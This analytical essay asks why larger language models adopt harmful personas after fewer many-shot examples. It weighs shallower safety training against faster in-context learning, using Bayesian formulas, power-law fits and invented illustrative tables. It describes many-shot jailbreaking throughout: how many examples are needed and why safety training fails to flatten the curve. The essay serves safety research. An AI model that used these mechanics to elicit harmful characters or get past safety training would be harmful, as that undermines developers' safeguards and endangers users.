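# Why larger language models need fewer examples to adopt harmful characters: shallower safety training or faster learning from context

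## What was found, and the two explanations of it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models that have been trained further, partly to make harmful answers unlikely. A prompt can undo some of this safety training for as long as the conversation lasts. For example, if the prompt contains many questions answered the way a psychopath would, the model becomes more likely to answer the next question that way too. Each question with its answer is called a *shot*, and *many-shot prompting* means giving the model dozens or hundreds of shots before the question that researchers score.

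*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured how models' behavior changes as the prompt includes more shots, or examples of harmful answers. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 almost never complied with harmful requests after five shots but often did after two hundred. On a questionnaire about malevolent personality traits, all five models in the study, from four developers, gave the harmful answer nearly every time once the prompt held about 128 shots. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer shots. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in models with public weights. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters began to match a harmful character after only a few shots, while smaller models often needed more.

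Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four models more recent than those of 2024 and found the same basic effect in three of them, where harmful shots raised compliance with harmful requests. Compliance stayed low in the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it against prompts of this kind.

A larger model may need fewer examples because safety training constrains it less, or because it learns faster from whatever the prompt contains. Understanding how these explanations differ requires knowing what safety training does to a model.

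### Many characters, one default

Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a *base model*. The text includes novels, interviews, speeches and forum arguments, and to predict it well, the model has to account for what kind of person is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of a story's characters. In one of their examples, a man must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, and writing a plausible next sentence requires some grasp of his motives.

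Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as holding a distribution of characters that narrows as the text goes on, rather than committing to one. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model plays the side that has "thought of" an object. If the human player gives up and asks for the answer, the model names something that fits all its earlier replies. If it generates that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one object and its replies only narrowed the set of candidates. The same reasoning applies to character. One callous answer is compatible with many speakers, including kind ones on a bad day, but after a hundred callous answers the speakers who remain plausible are mostly callous.

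*Post-training* is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, using examples, preferences or rewards to make helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one character, the Assistant, and makes it the default without erasing the others.

Some evidence for that view comes from the internal activity of models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three post-trained models to play 275 roles, from engineer to ghost, and recorded the activity that went with each. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the default Assistant. For one of the three models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, the researchers could also examine the base model, and the main dimensions there were nearly identical. They conclude that post-training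 "only loosely tethers" a model to its Assistant character. However, the base model was processing text that the post-trained model had written, so the comparison shows that the base model already distinguishes these characters, but not that it would produce them unprompted.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete an account of AI assistants this is, but the question about model size depends on only a modest part of it. A *harmful character* here is a consistent pattern of answers that post-training makes unlikely, such as psychopathic or power-seeking answers. The term implies nothing about the model's inner life. The pattern must survive post-training in some form, because otherwise a prompt could not bring it back so readily.

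The harmful behaviour returns through *in-context learning*, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training sets. This ability is usually useful. For example, a model shown a few sentences with their translations will usually translate a new one. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of its study, treats the harmful case as a special case of the same process. As evidence, it reports that performance on harmless tasks improves with the number of examples along the same kind of curve.

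### Scoring a character with yes or no

Researchers can use a personality questionnaire to estimate how close a model is to a harmful character without asking it for anything dangerous. One question in the version that Bigelow and colleagues used is whether the model agrees with the statement "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Answering "Yes" puts nobody at risk, but it fits a psychopathic character, and a safe assistant will normally answer "No".

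The questions come from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 of them for each character. The answer that fits the character is "Yes" for half of these and "No" for the other half. A model that had only become more agreeable over a long prompt would gain on one half and lose on the other, so a high score across both halves requires it to track what the statements mean.

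Measuring the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word is far more informative than collecting replies and counting the harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, the harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 with no shots and 1 in 500 after eight shots, a twentyfold increase. If a researcher draws 100 replies in each condition, the first batch will almost certainly contain no harmful answer, and the second will contain none about four times in five. The count will usually be zero both times, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the eight shots had no effect.

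Researchers usually report such probabilities as a *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of an answer. A lower value means a more likely answer. In the invented case, it falls from 9.2 to 6.2, a clear drop that is visible long before any harmful reply appears in a sample.

The problem with counting is general. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, a count over *n* samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that many queries have a small but real chance of producing a bad output, often below one per cent, including queries that a model refuses nearly every time. This matters for the size question because the two explanations differ on how far post-training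 lowered the probability of the harmful answer and how quickly shots raise it again. Most of that change happens at probabilities where a count is almost always zero.

Probabilities are also an imperfect measure, because post-training tends to make a model's answers more uniform whatever the subject. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to answer opinion surveys in the role of particular people. On more than half of the items, the same role gave the same answer every time, and the model's internal probabilities were concentrated on a single option. Post-trained models did this more than their own base models. A tiny probability for the psychopath's answer may therefore partly reflect a general sharpening of all answers rather than a special aversion to psychopathy. Anil and colleagues tested a similar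 possibility using a measure of insulting replies. When they artificially flattened Claude 2.0's probabilities, harmful replies became only slightly more likely, a much smaller change than the reduction from reinforcement learning. This suggests that sharpening explains little of the reduction in that model, but it doesn't show whether sharpening varies with size, which would affect a comparison between larger and smaller models.

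The first word may also disagree with the full reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) documents such mismatches between first-word probabilities and written answers in post-trained models. They are probably most likely with no shots, when a model may open with a preamble instead of a bare "Yes" or "No". After a few shots, the prompt has established the format. Unfortunately, the measurement with no shots also best shows what post-training did.

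Finally, it takes fewer shots to get a model to profess a harmful trait than to act on it. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave the harmful answer to nearly every personality question, but with 205 shots it complied with only 39 to 73 per cent of requests for harmful content, depending on the category. A shot count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test, and comparisons between model sizes have to use the same test.

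With these cautions, the yes/no test measures the *elicitation cost*, which is the number of shots needed before the harmful character becomes the more likely one. As shots accumulate, the probability of the harmful answer typically rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Larger models tend to have a lower elicitation cost.

### The two explanations

The first explanation is that post-training suppresses the harmful character less strongly in larger models. A larger model would then need fewer examples to adopt the character, even if each example shifted it no more than it would shift a small model. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. It reports that, among very small models trained on artificial data, larger ones needed more post-training before an unwanted behaviour stayed suppressed.

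The second explanation is that larger models learn faster from context, so each shot moves them further, whether the shots show psychopathy or something harmless. Even if post-training had suppressed the harmful character at least as deeply as in a small model, the larger model would still adopt it after fewer shots. Anthropic cautiously favoured this explanation. Larger models tend to be better at in-context learning "at least on some tasks", which would explain the result if in-context learning drives the effect.

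Which explanation is right matters to developers. If safety training suppresses harmful characters less deeply in larger models than in smaller ones, the remedy is more of the usual training, in an amount that grows with the model, which may be expensive. If larger models instead learn faster from context, matching the depth of suppression in smaller models would not be enough. Suppression would have to deepen with every gain in learning speed, far beyond what an ordinary conversation requires, just to keep the number of examples needed to elicit a harmful character from falling.

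Anil and colleagues tracked how likely models were to give a harmful answer as they went through ordinary safety training. On logarithmic axes, the answer's negative log-likelihood falls along a roughly straight line as shots accumulate. The line's starting height is its *intercept*, and its steepness is the *exponent*. Training raised the intercept, which makes harmful answers rarer at first, but left the line about as steep as before. Training aimed at many-shot prompts had the same result. The delay can be long, because a given rise in the intercept multiplies the number of shots needed, and it might suffice for a model that accepts only short prompts. Reducing the steepness would address the cause more directly, but if models learn harmful and useful behavior from context through the same mechanism, a developer who weakens one kind of learning may weaken the other.

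Which explanation is right also affects how to interpret a safety test. Suppose an evaluator finds that one model adopts a harmful character after 10 examples in its prompt and another after 80. This difference alone doesn't show that the first developer did a poor job of suppressing the character, since the first model may simply learn more from each example. The opposite mistake, assuming that a high number reflects strong suppression, is more worrying. A model that learns little from its prompt can need 80 examples even if post-training has barely suppressed the harmful character.

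The two explanations can both be true, because suppression and learning speed are different properties and both may change with size. Larger models might even be more deeply suppressed but learn so much faster that they still need fewer shots. Arora and colleagues found some evidence that one property can change without the other. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour without making it harder to learn from shots. That result covers one model at one size, so it doesn't show how much each property contributes to the fall in the number of shots needed as models grow.

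## How one falling number can have two causes

The number of examples needed to elicit a harmful character depends on both of the properties in dispute: how likely the character is before the model reads any examples, and how much the examples change that probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the two combine.

### From Bayes' rule to a shot count

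Bigelow and colleagues treat the shots in a prompt as evidence about whether the harmful character or someone else is answering the questions. Bayes' rule is simplest with odds instead of probabilities. If the character has a probability of 20 per cent, the odds for it are 1 to 4. The rule multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the shots would be if the character were answering than if someone else were.

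Suppose the odds against the character start at 400 to 1, and the character is twice as likely as anyone else to produce each shot. The first shot lowers the odds to 200 to 1, the second lowers them to 100 to 1, and after the ninth the character is more likely than not.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds after the shots are the log odds before them plus a term for the evidence, which Bigelow and colleagues write in this form:

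log odds for the character = −B + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of shots. B is the natural logarithm of the odds against the character before any shot, so B = 6 means odds of about 400 to 1 against, and each additional unit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The evidence rate, γ, is how much the first shot adds to the log odds in favor of the character. The discount, α, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much less later shots count. With α = 0, every shot adds as much as the first.

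The evidence term rests on the simple assumption that each answer that doesn't fit a hypothesis counts against it by the same amount. Every shot fits the harmful character, so the evidence counts only against the alternative. Without the discount, the evidence term would grow in proportion to N.

Log odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). As x rises from far below zero to far above it, this probability follows the same S-shaped curve that researchers see as they add shots. Bigelow and colleagues also equate the probability of the harmful answer with the probability of the character. This is a simplification, since a kind person might occasionally agree with a callous statement.

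The character becomes the likelier one when the log odds reach zero, which happens when γN^(1−α) equals B. Solving for N gives the elicitation cost:

N* = (B/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The formula closely predicts the behaviour of several real models, though a close fit doesn't guarantee that each parameter is right. N* depends on B and γ only through their ratio, so if the discount stays the same, halving B has exactly the same effect on N* as doubling γ.

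### Why evidence adds up slowly

With B = 6 and γ = 0.75, a model that counted every shot in full would reach even odds after 8 shots. With the discount at α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots, so 4 shots count as 2, 16 count as 4, and the model would reach even odds only after 64.

Bigelow and colleagues included it because of an observed pattern: when a model predicts a series of examples, its error on each new one tends to fall as a power of the number it has already seen. They therefore let the nth shot contribute A/n^α, where A is a constant. The first N contributions add up to approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, had derived the same term for a different process, the way small networks change as they train on more data.

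That explains where the formula comes from, but not why later shots should count for less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and attributes the discount to correlated observations. This seems plausible for a questionnaire, because once a model has read fifty callous answers to questions about other people's feelings, a fifty-first adds little new information.

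Models may also be poor at using a long run of evidence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested how well models learn the bias of a random process, such as a coin flip, from examples in the prompt. Three examples improved performance significantly, but models did not fully learn the bias even from 100. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) reports that models systematically discount past evidence when the evidence keeps changing. Discounting makes sense when old observations go out of date, but a model that did the same with a hundred consistent answers would give the earlier ones too little weight.

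These accounts differ in what they imply for safety. If a model lost a fixed fraction of its accumulated evidence with every new shot, the total would level off at a ceiling, and no prompt, however long, could overcome a B above that ceiling. Under the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the total grows more slowly with each shot but without limit, so enough shots overcome any B.

### Four models and two elicitation costs

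The table applies the formula to one small model and three larger ones, all with α = 0.5. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Model | B | γ | No shots | 4 shots | 16 shots | 64 shots | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 0.75 | 0.25% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 50% | 64 |
| Larger, less suppressed | 3 | 0.75 | 4.7% | 18% | 50% | 95% | 16 |
| Larger, learns faster | 6 | 1.5 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% | 99.8% | 16 |
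| Larger, more suppressed but learns much faster | 8 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50% | 99.97% | 16 |

For the small model, B/γ is 8, and its square is 64. For each of the three larger models, the ratio is 4, and its square is 16. A researcher who recorded only that the number of examples needed to elicit the character fell from 64 to 16 could not tell which larger model was tested. Any other pair of values with B four times γ would also give 16.

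The model in the last row poses the biggest problem for safety testing. With no shots, this model looks the safest of the four, giving the harmful answer about one-seventh as often as the small model. But from the third shot onwards it is more likely than the small model to give that answer, and it reaches even odds with a quarter as many shots as the small model needs.

The formula also shows how much rarer a developer would have to make the harmful answer to offset faster learning. For the model that learns faster to need 64 shots again, B would have to rise from 6 to 12, making the harmful answer about 400 times rarer, from roughly 1 in 400 to 1 in 160,000. With γ = 2, as in the last row, B would have to be 16, or about 1 in 9 million.

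The real problem is harder than the table suggests, partly because α may also vary between models. If a larger model had the small model's B and γ but an α of 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would again need 16 examples, since 8^(4/3) = 16. This would be another form of faster learning, but comparing γ alone would miss it. The γ values of two models are comparable only if the models have the same α.

The other complication is that B measures how unlikely the character is for any reason, and suppression depth is only the part of B that post-training added. Suppose the less suppressed model in the table had B = 1 before post-training, and the small model had B = 4. Post-training then added 2 to each, so the two developers suppressed the character equally. The difference in B would come from the base models' training text or from how each model learned from it. Without B values for the base models,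 a low B in a larger model is weak evidence that its safety training was shallow.

The same ambiguity arises when measuring how models respond to scientific evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives models evidence about a hypothesis piece by piece and tracks their confidence in the correct verdict. Final confidence depends on both a model's initial belief and how far the evidence moved it, so the study also measures the change in log odds. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 had moved furthest towards the truth, with an average shift equivalent to multiplying the odds by 2.7. Claude Opus 5 had moved least, with an average shift equivalent to multiplying them by 1.4.

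Sometimes both causes contribute. Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B sequences of words produced by a random walk around a hidden layout, either a ring or a grid. The model had to predict a word connected to the current one. It needed less context to settle on the ring than on the grid. The difference came partly from the starting odds, which were worse for the more complex grid. But a version of the formula that let only the starting odds differ fitted much worse than one that also gave each layout its own evidence rate and discount.

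Wurgaft and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on a mixture of tasks. The networks first learned a general method and later, in many conditions, switched to memorising the particular tasks they had seen. The formula for when they switch has the same structure as the one for N*, with an initial preference for simple solutions in place of B and training time in place of shots. Wider networks memorised more readily, which the fitted formula captured as a weaker initial preference for simplicity, corresponding to a lower B. This shows that a larger network can switch sooner because its starting preference is weaker. However, training is a different process from reading a prompt, and these networks were tiny, so the result is only weak evidence about Claude or Llama.

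### Why a steeper line does not settle it

It might seem that the solution is to look at the whole curve instead of the single point where it crosses 50 per cent. Anil and colleagues did this with a different formula, a *power law* for the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer after n shots:

negative log-likelihood = Cn^(−α) + K

C sets the intercept, α is the exponent, and K is a floor that the curve approaches when n is large. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes only if K is zero. Anil and colleagues interpret the intercept as how unlikely the harmful answer is with no shots, and the exponent as the speed of in-context learning. On that interpretation, a steeper line for a larger model is direct evidence that it learns faster.

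The α in this formula is the exponent of the power law, not the discount in the log-odds formula, though both go back to the same observation about power laws. A larger exponent makes the negative log-likelihood fall faster, whereas a larger discount makes evidence accumulate more slowly. In the rest of this section, "exponent" refers only to the power law.

Logarithmic axes have no zero, so when K is zero, the intercept C is the height of the line after one shot, when the model has already learned something. Steepness is a more serious problem. The next table gives the negative log-likelihood for the same four models and the local slope at 4 shots, which is roughly the percentage by which the negative log-likelihood falls when the number of shots rises by one per cent.

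| Model | After 1 shot | After 4 shots | Slope at 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.26 | 4.51 | 0.16 |
| Larger, less suppressed | 2.35 | 1.70 | 0.36 |
| Larger, learns faster | 4.51 | 3.05 | 0.47 |
| Larger, more suppressed but learns much faster | 6.00 | 4.02 | 0.49 |

The less suppressed model has a slope more than twice that of the small model, although the two have the same evidence rate and discount. Going from one shot to four adds 0.75 to the log odds in both. But the slope measures the proportional fall in negative log-likelihood, and the less suppressed model starts from a lower value. Its negative log-likelihood therefore drops by 28 per cent, against 14 per cent for the small model.

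A lower B can produce the same slope as faster learning at this point on the curve. A model with the small model's evidence rate and B = 2.1 would have a slope of 0.47 at 4 shots, the same as the model that learns twice as fast. But it would also give the harmful answer about 11 per cent of the time with no shots, so a researcher who looked at the curve's height as well as its slope would notice the difference.

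Faster learning moves the small model's curve to the left without changing its shape. With α = 0.5, doubling γ has the same effect as quadrupling the number of shots, so the faster learner has a slope of 0.47 at 4 shots and the small model reaches that slope at 16. The faster learner looks steeper at 4 shots because it is further along the same curve.

This creates a practical difficulty about where to measure. In the log-odds formula the slope of the small model is 0.07 at one shot, 0.16 at four and 0.47 at sixteen, so there is no single exponent to report. Anil and colleagues found something similar in an older family of Anthropic models. On the psychopathy questionnaire, a *bounded* power law described four sizes of model more accurately than the simple one, particularly at small numbers of shots:

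negative log-likelihood = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

This curve is nearly flat while n is well below the constant n_c, then approaches a straight line as n grows. When n equals n_c and K is zero, the local slope is half of α. If n_c differs between model sizes, two models with the same exponent can have quite different slopes over the tested range. A positive K also flattens the curve, especially at large numbers of shots.

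If the power law describes real models better, and the points lie on a straight line over the whole range, it no longer matters where we measure. But the simpler interpretation, which defines learning speed as the exponent, counts a model as learning faster whenever its negative log-likelihood falls by a larger proportion. For a rare answer, that proportion depends on how much the answer was suppressed to begin with. The larger exponents that Anil and colleagues found in larger models are compatible with faster learning, but in the log-odds formula a lower B would also produce steeper lines.

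An unchanged slope does not establish that learning speed is unchanged either. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, post-training raised the intercept but left the exponent about the same. In the log-odds formula, raising B from 3 to 6 while leaving γ at 0.75 would cut the slope at 4 shots from 0.36 to 0.16, and γ would have to rise to about 1.3 to keep the slope at 0.36. This does not show that post-training made those models learn faster, because the formula describes a choice between two answers, while the experiments measured whole written replies. Those replies had negative log-likelihoods above 100, much of which probably reflects the exact wording.

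### An earlier bound with the same two ingredients

The idea that prompt length depends on both a starting probability and a rate of evidence predates these experiments. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) modelled a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, with a small weight w, and a well behaved one. (The paper calls this weight α, a letter that already has two other uses.) The *distinguishability* of the two sources, β, is a lower bound on how strongly, on average, each further sentence from the badly behaved source favours that source over the other, measured in log-likelihood.

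They proved that if w is above zero, some prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to bring out the bad behaviour:

(1/β) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the badly behaved source. When w is small, log 1/w nearly equals B, and β corresponds to γ. The main theorem has no discount, so evidence accumulates in proportion to prompt length. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues let distinguishability shrink as a power of prompt length, and the accumulated evidence then takes the same form as γN^(1−α).

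Wolf and colleagues point out that a less likely behaviour may need a shorter prompt if it is easier to distinguish. For Llama models, they estimate log 1/w at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20, depending on the behaviour. Within these ranges, a behaviour with values of 30 and 20 would be about 160,000 times rarer than one with values of 18 and 5. Yet dividing log 1/w by β gives a prompt of 1.5 sentences for the rarer behaviour and 3.6 for the other. The last row of the four-model table shows the same effect.

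The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient, but a shorter prompt may also work. It therefore cannot rank two models by itself, because the model with the longer guaranteed length might still need the shorter prompt in practice. Wolf and colleagues compared the theory with behaviour in only one post-trained model, Llama 2 13B Chat, and the estimate of about three sentences was close to what they observed.

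Wolf and colleagues also found that the estimated distinguishability was only about a fifth as large in a model without post-training, for both of the behaviours they tested. Post-training might therefore have the side effect of making each piece of evidence for bad behaviour count for more, even as it makes the behaviour rarer. They leave this as a conjecture, and their estimates depend on separately trained stand-ins for the badly behaved source, since nobody can extract the real one. Arora and colleagues, whose formula has separate terms for starting probability and learning efficiency, reported no such side effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

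## The case that larger models learn faster from context

Anil and colleagues preferred this explanation because of a comparison of five models from the Claude 2.0 family. The models differed in their number of parameters, and the paper labels them only as tiny, small, medium, large and huge. After pretraining each model on ordinary text, Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. For each size, the researchers measured the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer at different numbers of shots and fitted a power law. Larger models had larger exponents, so the harmful answer reached a given probability after fewer shots.

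A hypothetical example shows how much the exponent matters. Suppose the harmful answer has a negative log-likelihood of 5 after one shot (a probability of 0.7 per cent), and the line has an exponent of 0.5 and no floor. The answer reaches a probability of 50 per cent after 52 shots. With the same starting point and an exponent of 0.7, it reaches 50 per cent after 17. Weaker suppression could also reduce the number to 17 with the exponent still at 0.5, but the answer would need a probability of about 6 per cent after one shot.

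Anil and colleagues found that the lines for models of different sizes had different slopes, as expected if larger models learn faster from context. Faster learning would widen the gap between the lines as the number of shots increased. If larger models were only less suppressed, and suppression affected only the intercept, the lines would be parallel, with those for larger models lower on the graph.

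### What shifts the line and what tilts it

Other experiments in the same study suggest that the steepness of the line is a fairly stable property of a model. Claude 2.0 had similar exponents for four dissimilar categories of harmful request. Changing the dialogue's formatting moved the intercept but barely affected the exponent.

Safety training had the same effect, even when Anil and colleagues aimed it at many-shot prompts. They trained a model to give benign replies to prompts containing up to ten shots, some harmful and some benign. After about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training, each additional shot still made a harmful answer more likely at roughly the same rate as before, in tests with up to 30 harmful shots. Reinforcement learning against the same kind of prompt gave a similar result on one of the smaller Claude 2.0 models.

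The main argument for faster learning is that if post-training sets the intercept but does not change the exponent, differences in post-training cannot explain why larger models have larger exponents. The cause must then be size itself, or something in pretraining that comes with size. This argument holds even if the five models had different amounts of safety training, because no amount would change the exponent.

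One result from the same experiments complicates this argument. When the researchers tested the specially trained models with benign examples instead of harmful ones, the exponent for benign answers fell to about zero, because the models had already learned to give those answers and more examples added nothing. Post-training can therefore flatten a line, at least when it teaches a model everything the examples would have taught. The exponent seems to depend both on how much the model still has to learn from the prompt and on how fast it learns. The argument also assumes that suppression leaves the exponent unchanged in models of every size, but the experiment with reinforcement learning against many-shot prompts tested only one smaller model.

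Anil and colleagues found that harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve as harmful ones. They tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. If both kinds of task share a mechanism, anything that makes a larger model a better learner in general should also make it quicker to pick up a harmful character.

A shared curve is only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, though, because very simple processes also produce power laws. In one that the paper describes, each shot contributes a vector, an attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier in the text) averages the vectors, and the rest of the network uses the average. As the number of shots n grows, the average approaches its expected value, and the remaining gap in the probability of the answer shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This toy model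 may explain the shape of the curves, but it doesn't explain why larger models have steeper ones, because its exponent is 1 whatever the network's size.

### Learning to misuse a word

If larger models learn faster from context in general, they should do so on tasks where there is no safety training to overcome. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested this with classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that follows these examples will score below 50 per cent against the true labels.

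OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 22.5 per cent accuracy when the prompt contained 32 examples with swapped labels, compared with 90.3 per cent when the labels were correct. The accuracy of small models changed little and mostly stayed at or above chance. Google's PaLM models showed the same trend, and they provide the cleanest comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure.

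This is all the more impressive because larger models probably start with a stronger prior for the labels' normal meanings. They are certainly more accurate when the labels are correct. In the log-odds formula, a larger model would have a higher B and still need fewer examples. That is possible only if its evidence rate has risen by more than its B, or if it discounts later examples less.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Because nothing about "foo" suggests positive rather than negative, B is close to zero and cannot explain a difference between sizes. Larger models still did better, and they gained more from additional examples in the three model families where the researchers varied the number. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance while the largest scored well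 above it.

A model has to understand the sentences before it can work out which label goes with which, so some of this advantage must come from better reading. This makes little difference to the number of examples needed to elicit a character, because a model that gets more out of each example by reading better still has a higher evidence rate. Wei and colleagues also found that only large enough models could classify long lists of numbers from examples, a task in which knowledge of language should help much less.

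Size alone, however, was not enough to make a model follow swapped labels. When the labels were swapped, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Post-training also mattered. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM were better than the base models at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following swapped labels.

### Small models can do it too

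*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) appears to confirm that small models cannot override the meaning of a label. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples with swapped labels. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model and task.

The measure is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, and no answer can match both. The accuracy figures in the appendix are more informative. On one set of film reviews, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.5 per cent with no examples and 37.4 per cent after eight examples with swapped labels, so it was following the swapped labels more often than the true ones. Mistral 7B fell to 37.0 per cent on another set.

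These figures also allow a comparison of different-sized models in one family, Google's Gemma 3. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the eight examples had swapped labels instead of correct ones. A larger loss means the model followed the swapped labels more.

| Task | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 17 | 9 | 30 |
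| Film reviews (IMDB) | 24 | 11 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 37 | 12 | 32 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Paraphrases (QQP) | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Average | 21 | 10 | 25 |

The largest model lost the most on three of the five tasks, but the smallest lost more than the middle one on all of them, so there is no steady trend with size. The range of sizes is much narrower than in PaLM, where the largest model is almost 70 times the size of the smallest, so a real but gradual effect could be hard to see.

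*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters can learn swapped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection, including models that don't use the usual transformer design. Together with Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures, this makes it hard to argue that only very large models can override what words mean. Some recent small models do so with eight examples, while the small models of 2023 mostly failed with 32. Larger models may still do it more readily, but something other than size has clearly changed since 2023.

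Small models can also follow a prompt more crudely, apparently by treating the labels in it as the only answers available. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12 per cent at best, and zero in four of the six models, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the examples had a balanced mix of labels. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog".

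A model can copy in this way without recognizing what the examples have in common. The personality questionnaire largely guards against such copying by balancing "Yes" and "No" answers. Tests with written requests lack this safeguard because the assistant complies in every example. If copying and inference change differently with model size, the two kinds of test could show different trends as models get larger.

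### An exponent that does not depend on size

The most awkward evidence for the learning-speed explanation is in an appendix to Anil and colleagues' own paper. Using the older family of Anthropic models to which they had fitted the bounded power law, with up to 52 billion parameters, they looked for a single formula to predict performance from both the number of shots, n, and the number of parameters, N. They call the result a *double scaling law*:

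negative log-likelihood = C₁(1 + n/n_c)^(−α₁) + C₂(1 + N/N_c)^(−α₂)

The first term depends only on the number of shots, so its exponent, α₁, is the same for every model size. The second depends only on size. Increasing the size lowers the whole curve by a fixed amount, but an extra shot reduces the negative log-likelihood equally in small and large models. The formula accurately fitted results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

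If larger models learned faster in general, they should do so on harmless tasks like these. Instead, they started with better scores and then learned at the same pace as smaller models. However, the researchers scored whole written answers, with negative log-likelihoods of roughly 10 on TruthfulQA and 100 on GSM8K. Much of that total probably reflects the exact wording of the answer, which might hide a difference in how quickly models learn what to say.

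Under this law, fitting a simple power law with no floor would still give larger models steeper lines, because they start from a lower value. If going from 1 shot to 16 took a small model from 10 to 8 and a large one from 5 to 3, the fitted exponents would be 0.08 and 0.18. Whether this affected the Claude 2.0 comparison depends on the floor fitted for each size, which the paper doesn't report.

However, the double scaling law did not fit the psychopathy questionnaire, so the effects of shots and model size could not be separated into two independent terms, at least not in this form. This is compatible with larger models learning harmful characters faster. But it weakens the argument that they do so because they learn everything faster, since the results on the harmful test differed from those on the two harmless ones. An explanation specific to harmful characters, such as a difference in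 suppression, could also produce this contrast.

### General measures of learning by size

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) also measured in-context learning on ordinary text, without task examples. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a passage with how well it predicts the 50th. The difference shows how much the model gained from the text in between. This gain was nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, and the result changed little when they chose other positions.

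Larger models predicted better at every position. Most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, after which models of all sizes improved by about the same amount. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models may store more information about the world and so need less from the context. They also point out that the later improvement may be harder for a large model because its predictions are already better.

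An earlier study is more favourable to the learning-speed explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that predictions improved steadily with model size at every token position except the first, where there is no context. Larger models also improved more quickly over the early tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models can detect patterns from less information.

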